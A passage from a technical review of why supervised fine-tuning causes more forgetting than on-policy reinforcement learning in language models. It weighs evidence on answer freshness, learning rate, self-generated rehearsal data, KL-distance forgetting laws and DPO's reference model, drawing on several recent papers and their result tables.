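Chen and colleagues provide the main evidence that freshness matters. They trained two Llama models (1 and 8 billion parameters) and two Qwen 2.5 models (1.5 and 7 billion) on one of three tasks: following instructions, with prompts in the style of IFEval; general knowledge, with multiple-choice questions from MMLU; and Countdown, a puzzle solved by finding a calculation that reaches a target number. Each task had 10,000 to 13,000 training examples. They measured forgetting on the other two tasks, as well as on a set of competition maths problems and two safety benchmarks.

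They compared three methods. Plain SFT trained on correct answers from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, Self-SFT trained on the starting model's own correct answers, and GRPO sampled five new answers per prompt at every step. They also ran REINFORCE on the two larger models. Each cell below gives the gain on the target task, then the average drop on the other tasks, both in percentage points. A negative drop is an improvement.

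| Model and target task | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instruction-following | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instruction-following | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
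| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

The general-knowledge rows are the most informative because the methods gained similar amounts there. GRPO improved both models about as much as SFT did, or more, with almost no loss elsewhere. The Countdown rows deserve less weight. According to *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, the SFT answers that Chen and colleagues released for this task contain no reasoning, so SFT also trained the models to stop showing their work. That might be why SFT on Countdown made the models so much worse at conversation. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's replies with GPT-4's, the win rate fell from 41.6% to 0.0% for Llama and from 36.5% to 0.4% for Qwen. GRPO changed both win rates by no more than about two points.

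Chen and colleagues' REINFORCE has no advantage estimate, so it is nearly the same as SFT on the model's own fresh, correct answers. It forgot less than plain SFT in every comparison, and usually far less, which is good evidence that a model can avoid most forgetting without any training against bad answers. But REINFORCE also learned less than GRPO in all six comparisons, sometimes much less, so it may have forgotten little partly because it changed the model less. On instruction-following with Llama, where it learned almost as much as GRPO, it forgot more than twice as much.

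REINFORCE and SFT differ in who wrote the answers as well as when. Self-SFT separates the two, because its answers are the model's own but stale. These are the drops for the two small models:

| | Instruction-following | General knowledge | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 1B:** SFT | 26.2 | 28.9 | 24.2 |
| Self-SFT | 6.9 | 34.6 | 25.3 |
| GRPO | 1.6 | 0.3 | −0.6 |
| **Qwen 1.5B:** SFT | 6.2 | 11.9 | 29.5 |
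| Self-SFT | 3.0 | 14.0 | 19.5 |
| GRPO | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

In half of these comparisons, the model forgot more when trained on its own answers than when trained on a 70-billion-parameter model's answers. Using its own answers helped preserve instruction-following but not general knowledge.

Iterative-SFT uses the same loss as Self-SFT and also trains on the model's own answers, but it generates new answers every epoch. Chen and colleagues tested it with the two Qwen models on instruction-following and general knowledge, training until it matched the target score of plain SFT. It caused little or no more forgetting than GRPO, even though it trained for more epochs than Self-SFT. Answers up to one epoch old therefore seem fresh enough to limit forgetting, and sampling once per epoch takes much less compute than sampling at every step.

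This is Chen and colleagues' best evidence for freshness, but Iterative-SFT both uses newer answers than Self-SFT and never shows the model the same set of answers twice. Either difference could be preventing the damage. Separating their effects would require a run that draws new answers from the *starting* model at every epoch, so that the answers are stale but never repeated.

Another of their experiments used ordinary SFT to train on answers that a model wrote over the course of a GRPO run. The result was slightly worse than GRPO on both gain and forgetting, but much closer to it than Self-SFT was. This data is technically off-policy, because an earlier run produced it, but it comes from successive versions of a model, each a little further from the starting point. Perhaps that gradual progression is enough to get close to GRPO's results.

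### Does the reward estimate explain it instead?

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, found a similar difference but explained it differently. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, which takes both images and text as input, on seven datasets of questions about images, one after another. By the end, accuracy on each dataset had fallen from its peak during training by an average of 10.4 points with SFT, and by 2.1 to 3.8 points with three reinforcement learning methods.

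SFT also reduced the model's general knowledge. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell from 47.5% to 30.6% after SFT, whereas GRPO raised it slightly to 48.3%. Training on the datasets in sequence wasn't the main cause of the drop, because SFT on all seven at once still lowered accuracy to 33.2%. ReMax, a reinforcement learning method that compares each answer's reward with that of the model's single most predictable answer, also lowered it, to 35.4%. GRPO preserved general knowledge but learned some datasets less well than SFT. On questions about pathology images, it reached 41.3%, compared with 62.2% for SFT.

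Chen and colleagues say the original paper attributed reinforcement learning's low forgetting to an implicit protective effect of the way it estimates advantages. They argue that the estimate can't be essential, because training with REINFORCE, which has no advantage estimate, also caused little forgetting. They also found that, in most cases, removing the KL penalty from GRPO didn't increase forgetting.

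In the June 2026 revision of their paper, Lai and colleagues make a broader claim about selective updates. GRPO makes no update when all of a group's answers get the same reward, whereas SFT always pushes the model towards the given answer, even if the model has already mastered the problem or cannot solve it. They call this explanation "empirically motivated instead of formally proven".

REINFORCE doesn't refute the new version, because it is selective too. It makes no update when all the answers are wrong, and its updates average zero when the answers are always right. Self-SFT is a better test. Its filter removes every problem that the starting model fails on all five attempts, so it never pushes the model towards answers that are out of reach, yet it causes a great deal of forgetting. Similarly, when Lai and colleagues ran GRPO after removing the problems that the model couldn't solve,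 forgetting rose from 2.3 to 4.5 points. If selectivity matters, it is probably because training leaves alone the problems a model has already mastered. That requires checking the model as it changes, so its effect is hard to separate from that of using fresh answers.

Lai and colleagues also used a learning rate ten times higher for SFT than for reinforcement learning, which could be a simpler explanation for the difference they found between the two.

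### Smaller steps

Perhaps SFT forgets so much in these experiments because it takes such large steps. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* tested this on Chen and colleagues' Llama models, using their training data and evaluation code. One set of SFT runs used the learning rates in their released script. The other set lowered the learning rate and the batch size and changed nothing else. Each cell again shows the gain first and then the drop.

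| Model and target task | SFT, script's settings | SFT, smaller steps | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | 9.3 / 33.0 | 12.1 / −0.6 | 12.0 / 1.2 |
| Llama 8B, instruction-following | 22.6 / 25.9 | 18.2 / 1.6 | 21.4 / 2.0 |
| Llama 1B, general knowledge | 4.3 / 24.0 | 6.2 / 2.7 | 8.7 / 0.1 |
| Llama 1B, instruction-following | 26.3 / 20.8 | 24.6 / 3.9 | 21.6 / 0.3 |

All the SFT runs trained on answers from the same 70-billion-parameter model, so the answers were neither fresh nor written by the model being trained. Smaller steps removed most of the forgetting and, on general knowledge, also helped both models learn more. On that task, GRPO was still clearly better for the 1B model, but with SFT the 8B model matched GRPO's gain and forgot slightly less. On instruction-following, the choice between SFT and GRPO depends on how much forgetting is acceptable for each point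 of new skill.

The learning rate in Chen and colleagues' runs is uncertain. Their appendix gives 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the 8B model, but the script uses 5 × 10⁻⁵. Rerunning the experiment at the script's rate produced losses close to the published ones, so the published runs probably used that rate. The rerun that lost only 1.6 points on instruction-following used the appendix's rate and a smaller batch.

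Chen and colleagues failed to reach the target with Self-SFT at a lower learning rate, but this doesn't necessarily conflict with the rerun. Batches of 16 instead of 128 give eight times as many updates per epoch, so small steps can still add up to a large change. The rerun also trained on a stronger model's answers, and a small model may learn more from those than from its own correct ones.

Smaller steps don't always help. When the same paper fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on bar exam questions, the best overall compromise for SFT gained 23.3 points on those questions and lost 9.9 elsewhere. Limiting the drop elsewhere to 2 points cut the gain to 7.3. Someone who looks only at the new task may also have no reason to choose the gentler settings. On a tool-use task, the harsher run scored 1.03 points higher but lost 9.27 points on everything else.

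*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) contains a clear counterexample. After one epoch of SFT on reasoning data, Qwen3-14B-Base's IFEval score fell from 64.2% to 54.3% at the higher of two learning rates, and to 40.5% at the lower one. The model also learned less at the lower rate, and a second epoch raised its IFEval score by only about a point. A partly learned new style may be worse than either the old style or a fully learned one, but these figures can't establish that.

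Training with smaller steps also takes longer. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, pretrained tiny models on English and fine-tuned them on Spanish until all reached the same Spanish score. Lowering the learning rate preserved more English, but only down to a certain rate. Below that rate, halving it doubled the number of steps and preserved no more English.

The learning-rate results rule out the simple version of the on-policy explanation, in which SFT forgets because its data is off-policy. Off-policy data can cause almost no forgetting in the same settings where it had seemed to cause severe forgetting. Fresh data may instead help by making large steps safer. Chen and colleagues list one learning rate per model, so Iterative-SFT presumably took the same large steps as Self-SFT and still forgot little. *Tune for Retention* similarly reports that a method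 in which a model learns from a prompted copy of itself tolerated a wider range of learning rates than SFT did, though not every rate. The rerun didn't include Self-SFT or Iterative-SFT, so it is still unclear how much fresh data helps once the learning rate is well chosen.

### Old answers as rehearsal

A model's stale answers can also protect it, if they serve a different purpose. Rehearsal, or replay, means mixing reminders of earlier material into the data for a new task. A language model can write its own reminders. Marek and colleagues give the reason this should work. For unfiltered samples from the starting model, the SFT loss is

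$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\big[-\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]=\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)+H(\pi_0)$$

and the entropy term never changes during training. Copying these samples is therefore the same, on average, as penalising distance from the starting model on those prompts. The gradient is zero at the start, as in the first derivation, but once the new task has moved the model, the samples pull it back. Staleness is an advantage here. Fresh, unfiltered samples would follow the model wherever it went and exert no average pull at all.

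Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Talking to Yourself*, tried this on five Llama and Qwen models. Before fine-tuning, each model invented questions and answered them. For the newer models, the prompt was nothing but the marker that opens a user's turn, and the Llama 2 models got a request for questions about everyday life. Sun and colleagues mixed 10,000 of these exchanges, unfiltered, with 10,000 examples of translation, summarisation and three other tasks. They compared this with fine-tuning on the tasks alone and with mixing in UltraChat, a public collection of conversations. These are IFEval scores after updating all the parameters:

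| | Starting model | Tasks alone | Tasks and UltraChat | Tasks and own dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.1 | 53.9 | 59.9 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 61.1 | 38.0 | 54.0 | 63.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 44.6 | 0.7 | 26.8 | 25.1 |

Self-written dialogues had the best score in 40 of 50 comparisons across models, benchmarks and two kinds of fine-tuning. But part of the benefit comes from mixing in any general conversation, as the UltraChat column shows. Models also sometimes forget a lot even with rehearsal, as Llama 2 7B did when it lost almost half of its IFEval score.

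The results depended heavily on which model wrote the dialogues. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B with dialogues from five other models, this time using LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. On grade-school maths, fine-tuning on the tasks alone scored 65.6%, and adding the model's own dialogues raised this to 74.2%. Adding dialogues from the larger Llama 3 70B gave 72.8%. Two other models' dialogues gave lower scores than the tasks alone: 62.4% with Qwen2.5-7B, even though it is better at this test than Llama 3 8B, and 50.3% with Llama 2 7B.

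The dialogues protect skills without rehearsing them. Only 5% of a sample from Llama 3 8B involved maths, logic or code, and when Sun and colleagues removed all such dialogues, the maths score was still 73.7%. By contrast, when they mixed in real training problems from the same maths test, the score fell sharply and then recovered slowly. They attribute the protection to the dialogues' familiar style. The penalty described above would also explain it, if preserving the model's everyday conversation keeps the shared parameters from moving far.

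Thinking Machines saw the same effect when it trained Qwen3-8B on internal company documents mixed with answers to public chat prompts. Qwen3-8B kept more of its conversational ability when it had written those answers itself than when the larger Qwen3-32B had written them.

The same kind of data, a fixed set of answers from the starting model, damages a model in Self-SFT and protects it in rehearsal. A reasonable explanation is that Self-SFT selects answers to change the model's behaviour on a narrow task, while rehearsal keeps all of them to preserve its behaviour across many topics. But the experiments differ in both filtering and range of prompts, and none varies one without the other. Qwen3-32B also got worse when it trained only on its own unfiltered answers, so rehearsal probably does a little of the same damage while preventing much more.

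The best evidence that the effect of reminder text depends on how it is used comes from an experiment in which Marek and colleagues used the same text in different ways. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. As reminders, they used either text that the model generated from an empty prompt or pretraining text from a different model, OLMo 3. Training the model to copy the OLMo text made it forget more than it did with no reminders. When they instead used that text to compare the fine-tuned model's predictions with the original model's, and penalised any difference, the forgetting almost vanished. Self-generated text worked equally well under this penalty.

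Copying self-generated text was less effective than the penalty, even though the two have the same average gradient. The penalty's gradient is much less noisy because it compares the probabilities of every possible next token, whereas copying treats each sampled token as the only right one.

Rehearsal can't help a model that has no spare capacity for new material. Marek and colleagues pretrained a model with 6 million parameters on 100 billion tokens, about 17,000 per parameter, and then taught it Spanish. Every improvement in its Spanish made its English worse, and a stronger penalty preserved more English only by limiting the gains in Spanish. A model of the same size that had seen 20 tokens per parameter learned Spanish without losing English. Developers now train some small models on as many as 60,000 tokens per parameter, so the limit could matter in practice. However, the evidence for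 it comes from models hundreds of times smaller than the ones people usually fine-tune.

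## Distance from the starting model as an explanation of forgetting

Fresh answers and smaller steps both reduce forgetting, perhaps because both keep the trained model close to the starting model. Shenfeld and colleagues go further and claim that this distance determines how much a model forgets, regardless of the training method. They measure distance as KL(π0‖π), averaged over prompts from the new task.

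A reliable law of this kind would be very useful because nobody can test every ability a model might have lost. With such a law, anyone who has both models could estimate the loss by measuring how much the answers to one set of prompts have changed.

### The evidence for a forgetting law

Shenfeld and colleagues used SFT and GRPO to fine-tune Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, chemistry questions or tool use, and tested it on six general benchmarks. When the two methods did equally well on the new task, GRPO left the benchmark scores almost unchanged, while SFT lowered them, most steeply after maths training. The training answers for SFT came from other models, such as DeepSeek R1 for maths and GPT-4o for chemistry.

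Reinforcement learning on language models takes too much compute to repeat hundreds of times, so Shenfeld and colleagues looked for the cause of forgetting in a much smaller network. In their task, called ParityMNIST, the network is given an image of a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct for an image of a 6. Most prompts to a language model also have many correct answers. They first trained the network jointly on ParityMNIST and on recognising pictures of clothes. They then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured forgetting as the fall in accuracy on clothes.

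The SFT labels were arbitrary. One version labeled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another labeled even digits 0 or 4 and odd digits 1 or 5. GRPO rewarded any answer of the right parity. Each method had about 500 runs, counting checkpoints saved during training.

Shenfeld and colleagues plotted forgetting against KL(π0‖π) and found that the runs from all the methods fell on a single curve. A quadratic fit accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). The two SFT labellings made the network forget different amounts for the same gain, but they lay on the same curve. For the language models, R² was 0.71, and Shenfeld and colleagues attributed the remaining scatter to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy.

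They also tried other predictors on the small network:

| Change between the starting and trained network | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(π0‖π) | 0.96 |
| KL(π‖π0) | 0.93 |
| Total variation (half the sum of the differences in probability) | 0.80 |
| L2 distance between output probabilities | 0.56 |
| Size of the change in weights, three measures | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Size of the change in internal activations, two measures | 0.52 to 0.55 |

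This is a good reason to look at a network's outputs rather than its weights, but it gives little reason to prefer one direction of KL over the other. The experiments also undermined a popular explanation, that reinforcement learning forgets little because it changes only a few weights. So few weights changed because the models were trained in bfloat16, a low-precision number format that rounds very small updates away. At higher precision, the sparsity disappeared and performance stayed the same.

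The correlation between distance and forgetting could still have a common cause, such as a high learning rate that increases both. The strongest evidence against this is an experiment that changed the distance deliberately. For each image, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which labels would give perfect accuracy while staying as close as possible to the starting network. SFT on these "oracle" labels caused less forgetting than GRPO. SFT on labels from a GRPO-trained network matched GRPO's balance of learning and forgetting. At least in this small network, training on fixed answers causes little forgetting if their distribution is close to the starting network's.

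Self-SFT also trains on the starting model's own right answers, yet it often causes a lot of forgetting in language models. The small network has only ten possible answers, so its training data can represent their proportions well. A language model has too many possible answers for a few samples per prompt to do the same.

### Mixed results in other language models

Chen and colleagues checked the law on their two small models, estimating the distance KL(π0‖π) from 100 examples per task. Each cell shows this distance, then the average drop on other tasks in percentage points.

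| Model and target task | Self-SFT | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, instruction-following | 52.4 / 6.9 | 61.1 / 26.2 | 2.6 / 1.6 |
| Llama 1B, general knowledge | 39.3 / 34.6 | 48.4 / 28.9 | 4.1 / 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 796.7 / 25.3 | 1254.7 / 24.2 | 70.6 / −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, instruction-following | 25.0 / 3.0 | 47.8 / 6.2 | 1.5 / 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, general knowledge | 3.0 / 14.0 | 9.2 / 11.9 | 0.4 / 0.5 |
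| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 896.1 / 19.5 | 846.6 / 29.5 | 34.9 / 0.9 |

GRPO moved least and forgot least in every row, as the law predicts. But in four of the six rows, the SFT run that moved further of the two forgot less. Across all 18 runs, the correlation between distance and forgetting was 0.52, so a linear fit would account for only about 27% of the variation in forgetting. The rank correlation is almost the same, 0.54, so the huge Countdown distances don't explain why the correlation isn't higher.

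However, distances from different tasks are hard to compare. If KL is summed over the tokens of an answer, tasks with longer answers will have larger distances. Training the Qwen model with GRPO on Countdown moved it by 34.9 and lowered its performance on other tasks by less than a point, while Self-SFT on general knowledge moved it by only 3.0 and lowered that performance by 14 points.

*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested the law on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Larger distances went with more forgetting of maths and instruction-following on one dataset, but the correlation was often negative on another, made up of biomedical questions. Each correlation rests on only six runs, so neither result is strong. *GFT* (2026) found that SFT moved a small maths model furthest and made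 it forget most, as expected. Distance therefore separates SFT from reinforcement learning fairly well, but Chen and colleagues' results give little reason to use it to choose between two kinds of SFT.

### The nearest model that succeeds

Why would reinforcement learning keep a model close when its reward contains nothing about distance? Suppose that a model answers a prompt wrongly half the time and has three right answers, with probabilities of 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. There are many ways to become right every time:

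| | Wrong | Right, common | Right, less common | Right, rare | KL(new‖start) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Keep the right answers in proportion | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| Copy a teacher who always gives the common one | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.20 |
| Copy a teacher who always gives the rare one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.00 |

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that keeping the right answers in proportion is always the closest option. Write p for the starting model's success rate and π0(·|right) for its answers after discarding the wrong ones. For any distribution q that contains only right answers,

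$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid\text{right})\big)-\log p$$

The last term is the distance required to always be right, and it is the same for every q. In the example it is ln 2, or 0.69. The other term is the extra distance, which is zero only if q keeps the old proportions. For the teacher who always gives the rare answer, the extra distance is ln 10, so the total is ln 20, or 3.00.

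This formula also explains why hard tasks move a model further under any method. The minimum distance is 0.11 for a model that starts with a success rate of 90%, and 3.00 for one that starts at 5%. A larger distance may therefore mean only that the model had more to learn.

The theorem extends this result from a single filtering step to a whole training run. It treats policy gradient (the family of methods that includes REINFORCE and GRPO) as a repeated two-part procedure. The first part discards the current model's wrong answers, and the second fits the model to what remains:

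$$q_t(y)=\pi_t(y\mid\text{right}),\qquad \pi_{t+1}=\text{the model in }\Pi\text{ with the smallest }\mathrm{KL}(q_t\,\|\,\pi)$$

Here Π is the set of models that the parameters can represent. According to the theorem, training converges to whichever always-right model in Π has the smallest KL(π‖π0).

The proof assumes that there are finitely many answers, each with a reward of 0 or 1, and that Π contains a model that is always right. It also assumes that Π is an exponential family, meaning that each answer's score before normalisation is a linear function of the parameters. Each fit must be exact, or the errors must add up to a finite total. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks don't generally form an exponential family, so the theorem describes a tendency rather than a guarantee.

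The proof also assumes that every model in Π gives every answer nonzero probability, which rules out a model that never answers wrongly. The theorem can therefore only describe a limit that training approaches.

The second problem is that policy gradient takes small steps instead of fitting the filtered answers exactly. Even in the simplest case, where each answer has one adjustable score, each right answer's score rises in proportion to how often the model already gives it, so the most common right answer becomes even more common relative to the others. By the time the example model is right 99% of the time, the right answers have probabilities of about 0.88, 0.09 and 0.02 instead of 0.59, 0.30 and 0.10. KL(π‖π0) is 0.84, compared with a minimum of 0.64 at that success rate. The model is still fairly close to the starting model, but it has lost variety that it should have kept according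 to the theorem.

SFT has no such tendency, and how far it moves a model depends on the teacher. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained Gemma-3-12B-IT and Qwen3-14B-Base on answers from Qwen3-32B. The Gemma model forgot much more broadly than the Qwen model, whose own answers were presumably more like the teacher's. On one science benchmark, the Qwen model trained with SFT even beat the models trained with reinforcement learning.

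On-policy data doesn't guarantee a small distance either. *Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends the formula above to models that are right only part of the time, and applies it to training in which a model writes the answers but learns from a version of itself with extra information in its prompt. This training moves the model towards whatever answers that version is more likely to give. Any such shift adds to the distance, even if it only favours one style of solution over others that are just as good.

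The theorem minimises KL(π‖π0), while the law uses the opposite direction, KL(π0‖π). In the example, KL(π0‖π) is infinite for every model that is always right, because the starting model sometimes gives answers that the new model never gives. If each of those answers instead keeps a probability of 1%, KL(π0‖π) is 1.6 for the proportional model and 3.2 for the model that copies the rare answer, so the proportional model is closer in both directions.

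The two distances don't always rise and fall together, because only KL(π0‖π) grows without limit as the model's probability of giving some of its old answers approaches zero. The theorem therefore supports the law only if they do, as they did in the small network.

### Penalties for moving away

Many reinforcement learning runs also include an explicit penalty for distance from the starting model. This penalty is separate from the tendency the theorem describes. Shenfeld and colleagues used no such penalty in their language-model runs, so something else kept those models close.

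Chen and colleagues tested the effect of the penalty by lowering its coefficient from 0.05, the value in their main GRPO runs, to zero. The balance between gain and forgetting stayed about the same for both model families and all three tasks, except for Llama models trained on instruction-following.

Such a small penalty unsurprisingly has little effect. With rewards of 0 and 1 and a penalty of strength β, the ideal model's odds of giving a right answer are e^(1/β) times the starting model's. At β = 0.05, that factor is about 485 million, so the penalty barely discourages the model from dropping its wrong answers. At β = 1, the factor is only 2.7, and the example model would ideally be right just 73% of the time. Even a small penalty favours keeping the right answers in the same proportions as in the starting model, whereas the reward alone is the same for any mixture of right answers.

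Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, found more forgetting than the earlier studies of reinforcement learning. They trained vision-language models on five recent tasks in sequence, including navigation, geometry and financial charts. These are results for a 4-billion-parameter model:

| Method | Average accuracy just after learning each task | Average accuracy at the end |
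|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.8% | 40.3% |
| GRPO without a penalty | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| GRPO with a penalty | 58.7% | 52.2% |

GRPO still lost a lot, about half as much as SFT. The penalty helped this model, but Luo and colleagues found that across three model sizes it always reduced learning and didn't reliably improve final accuracy. They attribute this to the choice of prompts, because the penalty limits how much the answers to the current task change, while forgetting happens on earlier tasks.

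### What β holds in place in DPO

DPO has a reference model in its formula, which makes it look as though it must keep the trained model nearby. It comes from the same penalised objective, reward minus β times KL(π‖π_ref). For the model that maximises this objective,

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Subtracting the rejected answer's reward from the chosen answer's cancels Z(x) and leaves the gap used in DPO's loss. But *f-PO* (2024) points out that this derivation assumes training has reached the optimum, which may never happen.

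β controls how large the gap must become before the training signal weakens. To treat a pair as correctly ordered with 90% confidence, the model must raise the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one by a factor of 9^(1/β) relative to the reference, which is 81 for β = 0.5 and about 3.5 billion for β = 0.1. Over 200 tokens, a difference of only about 12% per token would produce the larger factor, but a smaller β still requires the model to move further from the reference.

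The reference model doesn't keep the probability of either answer close to its starting value. Suppose it gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.30, the rejected one 0.60, and everything else 0.10. After training, the probabilities are 0.03, 0.003 and 0.967. With β = 0.1, the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.55, even though the chosen answer is only a tenth as likely as before. Almost all of the probability has moved to answers that appear in no training pair, and no term in the loss prevents this.

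*The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that KL(π‖π_ref) can grow without limit under DPO if the dataset covers the possible answers poorly, because DPO enforces its implicit penalty only on the answers in the dataset. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) shows that adding an SFT loss to DPO doesn't restore the missing guarantee. Online reinforcement learning with a KL penalty instead measures the distance from the starting model on the answers the model currently gives, so the penalty also applies to anything strange it starts writing.

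Neither method requires the model to stay close to the starting model on prompts outside the training set. Thede and colleagues' DPO models forgot much less than their SFT models on the same kind of data. The reference model may have helped, but DPO's formula doesn't guarantee that it will reduce forgetting. Developers also have a reason to choose a small β, which ties the model less tightly to the reference model. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) varied β for two 7-billion-parameter models and found that smaller values generally improved their scores on a chat benchmark, until β became too small.

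### Old and new behaviour as two peaks

Chen and colleagues explain forgetting by the shape of the distribution rather than its distance from the starting model. SFT minimises KL(target‖model), which heavily penalises a model for leaving out anything in the target. Researchers call this mode-covering, where a mode is a peak of the distribution. Reinforcement learning minimises KL(model‖target), which penalises a model for producing anything that is rare in the target. Researchers call this mode-seeking, because the model tends to settle on some peaks and leave out others. This description suggests that SFT should preserve old behaviour better than reinforcement learning.

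To find out why it doesn't, Chen and colleagues replaced the language model with bell curves on a line. The target had a large peak at −3, representing old knowledge, and a smaller one at 3.5, representing the new task. They trained the model until it covered most of the new peak, then measured how much of its overlap with the old peak it had lost.

The usual intuition held when the model was a single bell curve. The curve had to stretch or move to reach the new peak, and it lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old peak under the SFT objective and 0.70 under the reinforcement learning objective.

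The result reversed when the model had two peaks, one near the old target and one at 0.5. The reinforcement learning objective moved the second peak to 3.5 and left the first almost unchanged. The SFT objective stretched the second peak, took probability from the first, and lost 0.12 of the overlap. Chen and colleagues argue that language models are more like the two-peaked model because they already have many distinct behaviours.

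Step size also matters. The SFT run that lost 0.12 used a learning rate 15 times higher than the reinforcement learning run did. At that lower rate, SFT failed to reach the new peak. Reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting when the model's second peak started further from its destination.

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, analyse the two-peaked model mathematically. Let w be the share of the model's probability on the old peak, and α the share that it should keep. If the peaks don't overlap and the model already has the right shape for both, the two objectives become

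$$\text{SFT on new data only:}\quad \log\frac{1}{1-w}$$

$$\text{Reinforcement learning:}\quad w\log\frac{w}{\alpha}+(1-w)\log\frac{1-w}{1-\alpha}$$

The first is lowest at w = 0, so SFT on new data erases the old peak even though the model can represent both peaks perfectly. The second is lowest at w = α. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan prove that SFT erases the old peak even if the peaks overlap. They also show that the reinforcement learning objective barely moves an old peak that is already correct if the peaks are far apart. The bound on this movement contains a factor of exp(−δ²/8), where δ is the distance between the peaks in standard deviations. This factor is 0.61 at δ = 2 and 0.01 at δ = 6.

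However, the two objectives differ in their targets as well as in the direction of KL. The SFT target contains only the new peak, while the reinforcement learning target already contains both the old and new peaks. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) makes the same point.

The target seems to matter more than the direction. If a fraction λ of the SFT data comes from the old peak, the best w for SFT is exactly λ, so SFT no longer erases the old behaviour. If the target for reinforcement learning contained only the new peak, the best w for reinforcement learning would also be zero.

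In real training, the KL penalty adds the old behaviour to the target. But in most of Chen and colleagues' runs, GRPO caused about as little forgetting without the penalty as with it, so this theory attributes the protection against forgetting to a penalty that is mostly unnecessary for it.

The bell curves also leave out prompts, so old and new behaviour compete for the same probability. A language model has a separate distribution over answers for each prompt. Making one answer to a chemistry question more likely takes probability only from other answers to that question. A chemistry update can still damage the model's answers about history, but only because both depend on the same parameters, which the bell-curve model doesn't represent.

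### What distance on new prompts can't explain

The forgetting law has a similar gap, because a model could in principle answer every new-task prompt exactly as before and still have changed completely on other prompts. Shenfeld and colleagues say they have no mechanism to explain why changes in a model's behavior on the new task should damage its old abilities.

They do have some evidence that the two are connected. In the small network, training steps that caused a larger KL change on the digits tended to point more directly towards worse performance on clothes. In language models with similar new-task accuracy, SFT changed the internal representation of random Wikipedia paragraphs much more than reinforcement learning did. On a scale where 1 means no change, similarity to the starting model was 0.56 after SFT and 0.94 after reinforcement learning.

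Measuring the distance on old prompts gives an actual guarantee. Luo and colleagues prove that

$$\text{change in average old-task reward}\;\le\;B\sqrt{\frac{H}{2}\,\overline{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi)}$$

where π_old is the model before it learned the new task, B is the range of possible rewards, and H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens. The KL term is the average per token, on old prompts and answers written by the old model. For accuracy, B is 1. With answers of up to 200 tokens, an average KL of 0.0001 limits the loss to 10 percentage points. An average of 0.01 gives a limit of 100 points, which is no guarantee at all. Distance on the new task can stand in for this quantity only if the new and old prompts are similar enough.

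Luo and colleagues then tried to limit the change on old tasks without storing any old data. After each task, their method finds the weights that moved most and penalises further changes to them. Average accuracy at the end of the sequence was 67.3%, compared with 55.9% for the best ordinary reinforcement learning method, and answers to old prompts changed much less. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights gave only 56.2%. Which weights change evidently matters, and that may be why the total size of the change predicted forgetting so poorly in the small network.

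A developer also can't tell from a single distance which abilities have suffered. Wang and colleagues trained a model on maths using its own answers and guidance from a better-informed copy of itself. The model's score on logic puzzles fell from 81.6% to 74.5%, and its score on graduate-level science questions fell from 62.9% to 58.7%, while its scores on two coding tests and two tool-use tests rose slightly. All these changes happened in the same model, which has only one distance from the starting model on maths prompts.

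Across several such runs, the largest losses were on tasks moderately similar to the training data. Performance usually improved on very similar tasks and mostly improved on very different ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that the moderately similar tasks were close enough for training to affect them, but not close enough to benefit.

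## What rejected answers add to training

SFT on another model's answers teaches the task, but it also teaches the other model's phrasing, layout and mistakes, which move the trained model away from its starting point. A rejected answer can prevent some of this, because DPO trains the model on the difference between the chosen and rejected answers, which excludes anything they have in common.

### What cancels in a pair

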